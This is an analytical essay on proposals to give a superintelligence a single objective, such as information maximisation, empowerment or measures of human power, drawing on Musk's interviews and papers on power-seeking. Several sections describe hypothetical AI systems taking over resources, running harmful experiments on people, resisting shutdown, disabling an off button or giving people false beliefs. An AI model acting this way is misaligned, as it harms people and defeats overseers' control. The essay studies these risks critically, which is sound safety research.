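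Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described xAI's mission as understanding the universe, and argued that this required spreading intelligence and consciousness. He said an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny fraction more identical robots and would "lose the information associated with humanity". He did not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He also said he was describing probabilities, not certainties, and that an AI might not adhere to its mission.

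Musk repeated the point about control that August, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026). He told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it first. Landymore objects that it makes no difference who builds an uncontrollable AI, but it could if the first builder chose the AI's values, which Musk had told Patel was still worth trying.

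The proposal combines several goals that could each require a different action: satisfying curiosity, understanding the universe, watching interesting things and spreading consciousness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026), using one of Musk's own examples. Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz replies that this question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

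Whether an information maximiser would act on this depends on its formula. Suppose an AI thinks a town could be in any of eight equally likely states next year. If its score is the drop in its uncertainty about the town's state, it gets 3 bits either by waiting and looking or by demolishing the town now. The ideal information-seeker has no such incentive, because its hypotheses are about how the world works, including how the town would have developed, and demolishing the town would destroy the evidence it needs to distinguish between those hypotheses.

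### Are people an efficient source?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people produce information but deny that this would save them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare truth with symmetry. An AI that valued symmetry would not need to keep people for their symmetrical bodies or the symmetrical wheels they make, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. An AI that maximises information would likewise compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy.

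If information means entropy, people are a poor source of it. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute, at the 5.7 bits per word that Montemurro and Zanette measured for English, produces about 14 bits per second. A screen of 1,000 random pixels that changes 30 times a second produces 30,000. Even an AI that could measure every molecule in a person's body would get more bits from the body after boiling it, because at room temperature a molecule of water has an entropy of about 12 bits as a liquid and 33 bits as a vapour. Rewarding compression progress instead is no safer, because the AI could earn nearly the highest possible reward per bit received from encrypted zeros.

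People have a better chance of surviving if the AI maximises information gain, because noise doesn't add to it. But an AI that wants to learn general facts about people would soon learn less and less from each additional person. Suppose it wants to know what share of people have some trait, and initially considers every share equally likely. Examining the first thousand people would give it about 4.4 bits. Examining the other eight billion would add only about 11.5 bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit per person on average.

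Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), suggesting that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If detailed simulations required too many resources, it might run crude ones instead, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity.

*AI Needs Us?* answers that approximate models miss rare events, such as a small invention that changes an economy, and that the AI would still need real people to check its simulations against. One commenter replies that the AI would no longer need people once it had calibrated the simulations, and that even if it did, it could keep them on thousands of planets with artificial skies.

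Another commenter objected that the argument would equally justify turning people into computers that calculate more digits of pi. The author replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. But that reply adds a preference for complexity that is not part of "learn as much as possible", and the preference does not favour people over something even more complex. A superintelligence could presumably design something more informative than humanity, which was not designed for that purpose.

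Patel put this objection to Musk, asking why an AI would not find its own robots more interesting than people. Musk answered that extra copies of the same robot would add very little. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and Mowshowitz later made the same reply.

Musk could still argue that the AI should keep people as well because they use so few resources, but this depends on how the AI's score grows with its resources. An entropy-seeker that can keep adding screens gets as many bits from the last square metre of land as from the first, so it has no reason to leave any to people. An information-seeker may learn almost nothing from its billionth telescope, so a unique source of information, such as people, could be worth more to it than the resources they use, though it would need only as many people as it could learn from.

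The figure of one part in two billion also applies to a mature AI that can collect energy throughout the solar system. An AI built on Earth would first compete with people for land, electricity and raw materials. If it discounted the future, these early resources would matter most to it.

### Would it treat people well?

An AI could value data about people without caring what happened to them. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. Even if it started by studying happy people, it would eventually know a great deal about them and want to study something else. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and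 gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a factory farm, which depends on chickens for eggs but keeps them in terrible conditions because that is cheapest. The chickens' treatment improves only when someone with influence cares about them and not just about eggs. Breeding has also given some modern chickens breasts so large that they cannot walk. An AI that needed human data might similarly breed people to produce more of it, and stop keeping people if it found a substitute.

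In the interview, Patel asked why an AI that sought the truth about physics would care about human consciousness. He pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had made real discoveries. Musk replied that those scientists were in systems they could not escape and did not necessarily believe in. That may excuse some of them, but it also suggests that it is possible to do accurate physics while working for almost anyone.

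#### Harmful experiments

Musk pictures an AI that watches to see how humanity develops, which would give it a reason not to interfere. But watching often can't show what causes what. Suppose people who drink a certain tea fall ill more often than others. Either the tea makes them ill, or people who are already becoming ill tend to choose it. If the AI finds these explanations equally likely, and they predict the same pattern among people who choose their own drinks, watching those people won't help it tell which explanation is right. If it forced a random half of the population to drink the tea, it could gain up to 1 bit of information about which is right.

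*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A superintelligence has to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives every living person tumours to test millions of compounds. The experiment would be horrifying but informative. Ethical rules stop researchers from running many harmful experiments, so people do not know the results, and an information maximiser may expect to learn more from these experiments than from repeating permitted ones.

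The AI would have two reasons for restraint, though neither would protect any particular person. It would avoid using up subjects it might need later, and it would have to leave some people alone as a control group.

#### Training an AI to be curious

Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. He imagines a company that rewards an AI whenever it acts curiously. The AI finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons, but the company cannot tell from this behaviour exactly what the AI values.

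If an information maximiser's goal were to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could succeed by emptying the solar system. Its goal might instead cover only things that already exist, and it might forbid people to have children because they would make the goal harder to achieve. The forum essay *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that instilling maximal curiosity is about as hard as instilling human values, and would not protect people even if it worked.

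Musk told Patel that engineers need better tools for looking inside an AI and tracing its mistakes. He said that testing inventions against the laws of physics would keep an AI truthful. Patel objected that an AI could design a working engine and still lie to people about it. Physical tests also cannot show whether the AI wants to keep people alive.

Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could then tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Musk's remarks to Patel suggest he might reply that nobody will be able to give orders to a superintelligence for long, so its values matter more than its obedience. But that makes it even more important to choose the right values the first time.

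### Sensors, computers and energy

An information maximiser could harm people without being interested in them. Under almost any version of the goal, it could raise its score with more sensors, computers and energy, which would take land and materials that people also need.

An agent that seeks entropy gets twice as many bits from twice as many random pixels. An agent that seeks compression progress needs data to compress, memory to store them and computing power to find patterns. An agent that wants to keep as many future histories as possible reachable gets more options from nearly every resource.

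An information maximiser gains less from each sensor it adds to measure the same quantity. If the sensors' errors are independent, quadrupling the number of sensors halves the error of their average, which provides about 1 more bit. About a thousand sensors therefore provide 5 bits more than one sensor, and a million provide 10 bits more. But if the utility function counts only information, even a tiny expected gain is a reason to build another sensor.

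An information maximiser has a reason to acquire computing power, which helps it plan better experiments, and energy, which keeps its computers and sensors running. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not learn anything afterwards. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would eventually take Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

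The exceptions are agents with a low cap on their score or little left to learn, which might need few resources.

### The debate over power-seeking

The instrumental convergence thesis is the idea that agents with very different goals would all want resources. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, some things would help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

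Thorstad argues that this does not show AI would disempower humanity. Power can be useful for most goals even if most agents do not seek it, and agents that seek some power may not take enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

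This is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would be dangerous, but it offers little reassurance about a pure information maximiser, which by definition has no other values to restrain it. Thorstad's doubts about whether anyone would build such a single-minded agent are more relevant. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that the model did not treat the stated aim as its only one, but it does not show what an AI would do if its training had left it with a single goal.

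#### Counting possible goals

Other arguments that AI systems would seek power are mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning the rewards favour choices that keep more states within reach. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

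Thorstad answers with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments favour going there. Designers could then make AI harmless by giving it a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do.

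We already know an information maximiser's goal, so we can predict what it would do without counting possible goals. An entropy-seeker might enter a Dreamland full of static if it expected less entropy elsewhere, whereas an information-seeker would stay out if it already knew what was inside.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. This resembles the humans-as-data argument and has a similar weakness, because an agent can lose some options by disempowering people but gain more by using their resources.

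#### When a fixed goal leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the opposite side in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, where an outcome can be a whole history of observations. These objectives include most of the information measures that can serve as utility functions.

One definition of catastrophe compares two agents. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. If it controlled a robot, the robot would probably fall over and do little harm. The second knows the world well but pursues a goal unrelated to those preferences, and may rearrange the world into something worthless. A result counts as catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold set between the values these two agents achieve.

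Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold. In simplified notation, the minimum is

(1/p) × D(s, u).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. The threshold is s, and u is roughly the value that an unrelated goal would produce. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and u. If s is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences. The factor 1/p appears because the agent is unlikely to be able to bring about any one good outcome, so the objective must identify many of them.

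A formula for information gain that was 1,000 bits long could contain at most 1,000 bits about anyone's preferences. A sufficiently capable agent that maximised this formula would therefore cause a catastrophe.

However, the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. This rules out from the start the humans-as-data argument, which is that futures rich in information also tend to be good for people. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share the same value, but the groups still have to be independent. The results show how much a designer would have to specify if information and human welfare were unrelated, but not that they are unrelated.

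Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can do some good even if its objective contains very little information about the designer's preferences. In practice, developers limit an agent by keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier model, or by stopping its training early. Both methods can be seen as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, so they would restrict what an information maximiser is supposed to maximise.

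### Dangerous exploration

The information-seeker of Orseau et al. avoids traps that would end its learning. Suppose it expects to learn 100 bits over the rest of its life. An experiment would provide another 5 bits, but has a 10% chance of destroying the agent before it learns anything. The expected total with the experiment is 0.9 × 105, or 94.5 bits, so the agent does not run it.

Now suppose the experiment is safe for the agent but has a 10% chance of destroying a town, from which the agent expects to learn 2 of its 100 bits. The expected loss is 0.2 bits, so the agent goes ahead. Trap avoidance protects other people only to the extent that the agent still expects to learn from them.

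Agents that explore to collect rewards may not even protect themselves. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents whose policy is guaranteed to approach the best possible value in every computable environment. They prove that, with probability 1, any event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. The agent therefore either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

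The theorem assumes "No Heaven" in the true environment, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. In the theorem's technical sense, an event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability, such as 1%.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff ten times, survived, and decided never to jump again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the eleventh jump. An agent that never jumped again would fall permanently short in that environment, which would break its guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of jumps. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is at most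 0.7%.

For agents that have to approach the best value only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that each event either happens or stops being accessible on a regular basis.

The theorem does not apply directly to a pure information-seeker, which has no guarantee about rewards, but it does apply to agents that seek both information and rewards. Two that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts by maximising expected information gain and otherwise try to collect rewards. Both end up destroyed or incapacitated, even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

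The paper concentrates on the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers any event that the agent's history would reveal, such as the destruction of a city. If the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause such an event, and its chance of success stays above some fixed level, it will eventually do so.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable given the risk. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a person, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

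## How does it compare with other proposed utility functions?

Information maximisation is one of several proposals to give an agent a single measurable quantity to increase. In others, the agent would maximise its control over its own percepts, the futures open to it, the power of people, the part of the future that grows out of human history, or the variety of happy experiences. Many of these quantities are measured in bits and have similar formulas, but maximising them would lead to very different choices.

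### Four rooms

Suppose an agent has to choose between four rooms. In the still room, nothing changes. In the screen room, a screen shows 10 new random bits at each step. The machine room has a dial with 16 positions and a ring of 16 lights. Each position turns on one light, but the agent does not know how far the lights are offset from the dial. All 16 offsets are equally likely, and one trial reveals the correct one. The switch room has eight switches that each control one lamp, and the agent already knows which lamp each switch controls.

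An entropy-seeker picks the screen because it provides 10 bits at every step, while the machine provides 4 bits once. An information-seeker picks the machine because it has nothing to learn from the other rooms. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, which gets 1 for each correct prediction, can score perfectly in the still room. It would do as well with the switches, since it knows what they do, but any chance of a switch sticking makes the still room better.

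### The agent's own empowerment

An agent that wanted control would choose the switches. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat an agent's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Its empowerment is the most information that these messages can carry:

E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions for A.

Here A is the agent's next n actions, S is the percept that follows them, and I is their mutual information, which is the entropy of the percept minus the entropy that remains once the actions are known.

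The eight switches give the agent 8 bits of empowerment, because each of their 256 settings produces a different pattern of lamps. If each lamp did the opposite of its switch setting one time in ten, the agent's empowerment would fall to 4.25 bits. The screen gives the agent none, because nothing it does affects the picture. The machine gives it none before the trial, when every light is equally likely wherever the agent sets the dial, and 4 bits afterwards. Salge and Polani (2017) make the general point in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that an agent's ignorance lowers its empowerment in the same way as noise in the world does.

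Empowerment therefore also measures information received, but the information is about the agent's own actions, so the agent can keep changing the lamps without learning anything.

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a utility function that designers would not have to rewrite for every new system. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and that players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to value the number of moves open to them. They suggested that a general drive for control might help animals survive, but they were not proposing it as a goal for a superintelligence.

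Empowerment can serve as an ordinary utility function, because each state of the world gets one number and the agent can choose the action with the highest average for the next state. The number measures what the agent could do rather than what it will do, so, as Salge and Polani explain, the agent might like to have the option of jumping off a cliff without ever wanting to jump. A dead or broken agent has no empowerment, which gives the agent a reason to preserve itself. In simulations, agents maximising empowerment balanced a pendulum and a bicycle without being given that task.

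The main objection to empowerment as a final goal is that an agent can control its percepts without controlling anything that matters. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Maximising empowerment will preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if they are useless. By the same reasoning, an agent could put a panel of 1,000 lamps in front of its camera and get 1,000 bits of empowerment at every step.

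People might also fare badly with an agent that seeks its own empowerment. The humans-as-data argument relies on people being hard to predict, but unpredictability gives this agent a reason to stay away from them. Salge and Polani describe a computer-game companion that avoided standing in front of the player because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. It fled less readily when the designers had it assume that the player would not kill it. An agent with enough power might prefer to control people instead of avoiding them. Salge and Polani note that control over something two agents share is a limited resource, so if one has full control, the other has none.

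### Causal entropic forces

In 2013 Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces, which push a system towards states with a higher entropy of possible future paths. Salge and Polani call this principle closely related to empowerment, but say it is motivated by a hypothesis about thermodynamics, whereas empowerment draws on evolution and psychology.

Randomness raises this score, just as it raises a count of reachable histories. If the agent acts at random, the next percept has an entropy of 8 bits in the switch room and 10 bits in the screen room, so the agent would favour the screen room, but it would favour the switch room if the screen showed only 7 bits. Empowerment subtracts the screen's bits as noise, however many there are.

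Information-seeking also subtracts noise from an entropy, but what remains there is knowledge, not control.

### Human power

Salge and Polani also apply the formula to people. Their robot acts to increase a person's empowerment, calculated from the channel between the person's actions and the person's percepts. They offer this as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A robot would struggle to apply a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this "bottom-up" approach with attempts to define ethical behaviour from the top down.

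In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that the person can pass, and low when the robot stands so close that it gets in the way. Salge and Polani add a measure of how much the person's actions can influence what the robot perceives. This gives the robot a reason to stay within the person's reach and to react predictably, so that the person can learn to direct it.

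They do not present these measures as a complete ethics, and they expect a robot's main task to come first. They also warn that the results depend on how far ahead the robot looks. For example, an environmental law restricts what people can do now to prevent damage later, so a robot that looked only a few steps ahead would count the law as a loss.

#### Other people in the room

Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They compared the bystander's empowerment when the assistant was trained with its empowerment when the assistant followed a reference policy, such as acting at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions.

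The assistant's goal gave no weight to the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander must lose overall if the assistant makes enough choices that help the user and harm the bystander. For example, if it makes ten more such choices than the reference policy would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the total loss is at least 5 bits. The bystander is then worse off unless it gains at least that much elsewhere. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage, and the rate of damage varied widely with the assistant's objective, even on the same grids.

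#### A fair total

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace the capacity of a channel with the ability to achieve goals. If V(g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g if they had it, their power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals they might have.

The AI does not need to know which goal the person has. A person who can choose between k certain outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. The parameter ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, makes reliable outcomes count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results gives log₂(4 × (½)²), or 0 bits.

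Suppose the agent is choosing a room for a person who might want to see any of the possible displays next. The switches give the person 8 bits of power and the still room 0. The screen gives −10 bits, because each of its 1,024 pictures has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing, whatever the person does. The machine gives −4 bits before the trial and 4 bits after it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the theory further. They combine the power of different people, here written W₁, W₂ and so on, into a total:

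P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξWᵢ), summed over all people.

A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, the value in the 2025 version, and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If one of them is left with no choice, their term rises from ½ to 1. The sum then stays above 1 however powerful the other person becomes, so P is negative.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's last bit and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can make up for the loss of one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the combined gains of eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

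Their formula also allows for human error. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but long menus lead to mistakes. If a person picks the option they want 20 times as often as any particular alternative, and ζ is 2, the best menu has about 19 options. A robot using their formula would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the order is a mistake.

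Heitzig and Potham acknowledge less welcome effects. The AI would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, since people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. They are not sure that such behaviour is undesirable, because the AI would do it only when it increased human power as they measure it. But that is a good reason only if the measure is right, and they say that it will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Their AI therefore favours actions with higher scores rather than always taking the highest-scoring one.

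### Logical depth relative to human history

The forum post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* proposes a goal meant to keep humanity in existence. Logical depth, a measure introduced by Charles Bennett, is roughly the time a computer would need to produce an object from its shortest description. A long row of 1s is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the program only has to copy it out. An agent that seeks depth therefore has no use for random noise.

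After commenters found problems with the first formula, the author proposed a new one in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

D(u) is the depth of the future universe u, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has h, a description of humanity and its history. The score, D(u) − D(u/h), is the computing time that h saves. If an AI wiped out humanity and filled the galaxy with unrelated machinery, h would save almost no time, so the score would be close to zero. A future that continued human history would score much higher.

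Suppose human history has a depth of 1,000 units of computing time, and its continuation takes another 500. The continued future scores 1,500 − 500 = 1,000. But the AI could also kill everyone and keep only an archive containing h. The archive has a depth of 1,000, and a computer that already has h can reproduce it almost at once, so it also scores about 1,000. The author estimates that having h saves at most about D(h), so no future can score much higher than these two. A commenter on the first post raised a similar possibility, in which the AI scans everyone's brain, stores the data securely and kills the originals.

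A commenter on the second post suggested that the AI might repeatedly scramble h with a hash function, which turns data into a meaningless string, and fill the universe with the result. Another objected that the proposal depends almost entirely on h, since a designer who could describe everything essential about humanity could simply tell the AI not to let it disappear. The author replied that a designer could include everything that might be relevant without deciding what was essential. This would make h easier to write, but h still would not specify which parts need to stay alive.

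None of the four rooms is deep in itself. The agent could use the switches to display the results of a long calculation based on human history, but the formula does not favour calculations that anyone would care about.

### Information utilitarianism

*Information Utilitarianism* (Heyman, 2021) addresses a problem with total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering. A superintelligence with that goal might design one optimally happy being, give it one optimally happy life, and fill the universe with copies. To prevent this, Heyman would count the joint information content of all happy experiences. He leaves the measure open but suggests something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces all the experiences together.

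Under this objective, duplicate experiences add almost nothing to the total. If a thousand people have identical experiences that each take a million bits to describe, the total is only slightly more than a million bits, whereas it is a billion if their experiences have nothing in common. Heyman expects a superintelligence with this goal to support a great variety of happy beings, and probably to keep humanity, since it would make little sense to destroy an existing species and design a new one. But this is only a guess about efficiency, and a superintelligence might decide otherwise if it needed the same resources for more varied minds.

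Heyman points out that if suffering is treated in the same way, an AI that has already tortured one person would add very little to the total by torturing a second in almost the same way. Another problem is that Kolmogorov complexity is high for random data. An experience includes what a person perceives, so a happy person who takes in every pixel of the random screen has about 10 bits of new happy experience per step, while someone equally happy in the still room has almost none.

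### What the quantities leave out

The table gives each room's score for the first step unless otherwise noted. The last two rows assume that a person is in the room, and the last row also assumes that the person is happy there.

| Objective | Still room | Random screen | Unknown machine | Known switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 1, or slightly less if a switch might stick |
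| Entropy-seeking (bits) | 0 | **10** | 4 | 0 |
| Information-seeking (bits) | 0 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| The agent's own empowerment (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0, then 4 after a trial | **8** |
| Entropy of possible next percepts (bits) | 0 | **10** | 4 | 8 |
| Logical depth relative to human history | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Depends on what the agent displays |
| Human power, with ζ = 2 (bits) | 0 | −10 | −4, then 4 after a trial | **8** |
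| New information in happy experiences (bits) | About 0 | **Up to 10** | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |

Each of these proposals replaces a description of what people value with a quantity that is easier to define, so anyone who proposes one has to show that maximising it leads to a good outcome. Control helps animals survive, and a varied society is better than a uniform one, but the examples of the lamp panel, the archive and the happy viewer of random pixels give us reason to doubt that the highest scores on these measures would be good.

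Entropy, information gain, the agent's own empowerment and the entropy of future paths do not refer to people, so an agent can maximise any of them in an empty universe. Human power, relative logical depth and information utilitarianism refer to people, or to conscious beings generally, so they assign no value to a random screen or a panel of lamps unless it somehow involves such beings. This is an advantage, but the designer then has to define those beings. Salge and Polani note that a robot would need to recognise a human and know what that human can do and perceive, and Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human.

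Mentioning people in the formula also does not settle what is good for them. If every pattern of lamps counts as a possible goal, a prisoner in the switch room has 8 bits of power, while a free person choosing between 100 careers has only 6.6. A designer can avoid this by leaving lamp patterns off the list of goals or grouping them together, but either requires judging which choices matter. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The list would then bring back some of the human values that the formula was supposed to do without. Information utilitarianism is the only one of these proposals that requires anyone to be happy.

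### Every utility function as a code

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitably chosen code, so information seems to be the goal of every agent.

An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes it treats as probable, using −log₂ P(x) bits for an outcome x with probability P(x). To turn a utility function u into a code, we choose

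P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are not the agent's beliefs. They only determine the lengths of the descriptions. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits, so each additional unit of utility makes it one bit shorter.

For the information-seeker, the machine room has a utility of 4 and the other three rooms have 0, so Z is 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19. The code describes the machine room in 0.25 bits and each of the others in 4.25. (Fractional lengths can be read as averages over long messages.) An even chance of the machine room or the still room has an average length of 2.25 bits and an expected utility of 2, so average length also ranks gambles correctly. If we score the machine before its trial, the agent that seeks its own empowerment needs a different code, in which the switch room takes 0.02 bits and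 each of the others takes 8.02.

If utility has no upper limit, Z can be infinite, and no ordinary code has the required lengths. In the comments, johnswentworth explains that we can still calculate how many more bits one outcome needs than another. A commenter objected that maximising utility may hardly shorten the description. If the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them, getting what it wants shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58.

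The result holds for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, so it doesn't help us choose one. The agent's values are contained entirely in the code, which gives shorter descriptions to the outcomes the agent prefers. A sadist's code would give the shortest descriptions to worlds full of suffering. An entropy-seeker's code would give them to the histories the agent had considered least likely, which ordinary codes give the longest descriptions.

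This also explains why minimising description length need not lead to a dull world. One commenter asked why a creature that only tries to predict the world would not sit in a dark room, as the prediction-seeker does in the still room. The suggested answer was that the creature first predicts a world it would like, then makes the prediction come true. But someone has to supply an AI's first prediction, which means deciding how good every outcome is, just as they would if they wrote the utility function directly.

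## Does information work better as one part of an objective?

An agent can want information for its own sake or for what the information helps it do. A pure information maximiser wants it only for its own sake. An agent that wants something else, such as a working factory, wants information that helps it get there, even if its utility function doesn't include information. Several designs combine information with another goal, so the agent wants information for both reasons.

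### What evidence is worth to other goals

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

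Suppose the machine that is 90% sure its pump is sound has to keep the pump or replace it. A new pump costs 20, and keeping a faulty one costs 100. Keeping the pump has an expected cost of 10, so without further evidence the machine keeps it. A free test that is right nine times in ten changes this:

| Test result | Probability | Chance of a fault afterwards | Expected cost of keeping | Cost of replacing |
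|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.18 | 50% | 50 | **20** |
| No fault | 0.82 | 1.2% | **1.2** | 20 |

The machine now replaces the pump if the test reports a fault and keeps it otherwise. Its expected cost falls from 10 to 4.6, so the test is worth 5.4.

Suppose the test reports no fault, and the machine could run a second test of the same kind. If the second test reported a fault, the chance of a fault would rise to 10%, but keeping the pump would still be cheaper than replacing it. The machine would keep the pump whatever the result, so the second test is worth nothing to it. An information-seeker would run the test anyway, because it would expect to gain 0.03 bits.

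Good's result holds because an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done before. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, presents the proof as a comparison of two expected values. An agent that sees the result before acting can choose the best act for each result, so its expected value is the average of those best values. An agent that acts without the result has to choose one act for every case, and the expected value of its best choice cannot be larger. The theorem is only about expected value, so learning the result can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. In 9% of cases, the machine will replace a sound pump because the test was wrong.

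### When free evidence can hurt

According to Wheeler, the traditional view is that learning has a hidden downside in apparent exceptions to the theorem. This is clearly true in some cases. Pruss (2026) points out that starting a car uses gasoline, which could lower the value of a bet by more than the information was worth. In one of Schwarz's examples, reading a plot summary ruins a crime novel by revealing the villain.

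Other exceptions are harder to explain this way. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and lose. If the hand is at an even number, they would buy the same bet on odd and lose again. They would do better not to look, because they would then refuse both bets. The example assumes that they cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received, since otherwise they could work out the position of the hand. Good's proof assumes that they can.

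Looking can also reveal what somebody else predicted. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she expected this and takes the black box. While the agent is still deciding whether to look, the black box has an expected value of 50 cents. This assumes the agent treats the contents as already fixed.

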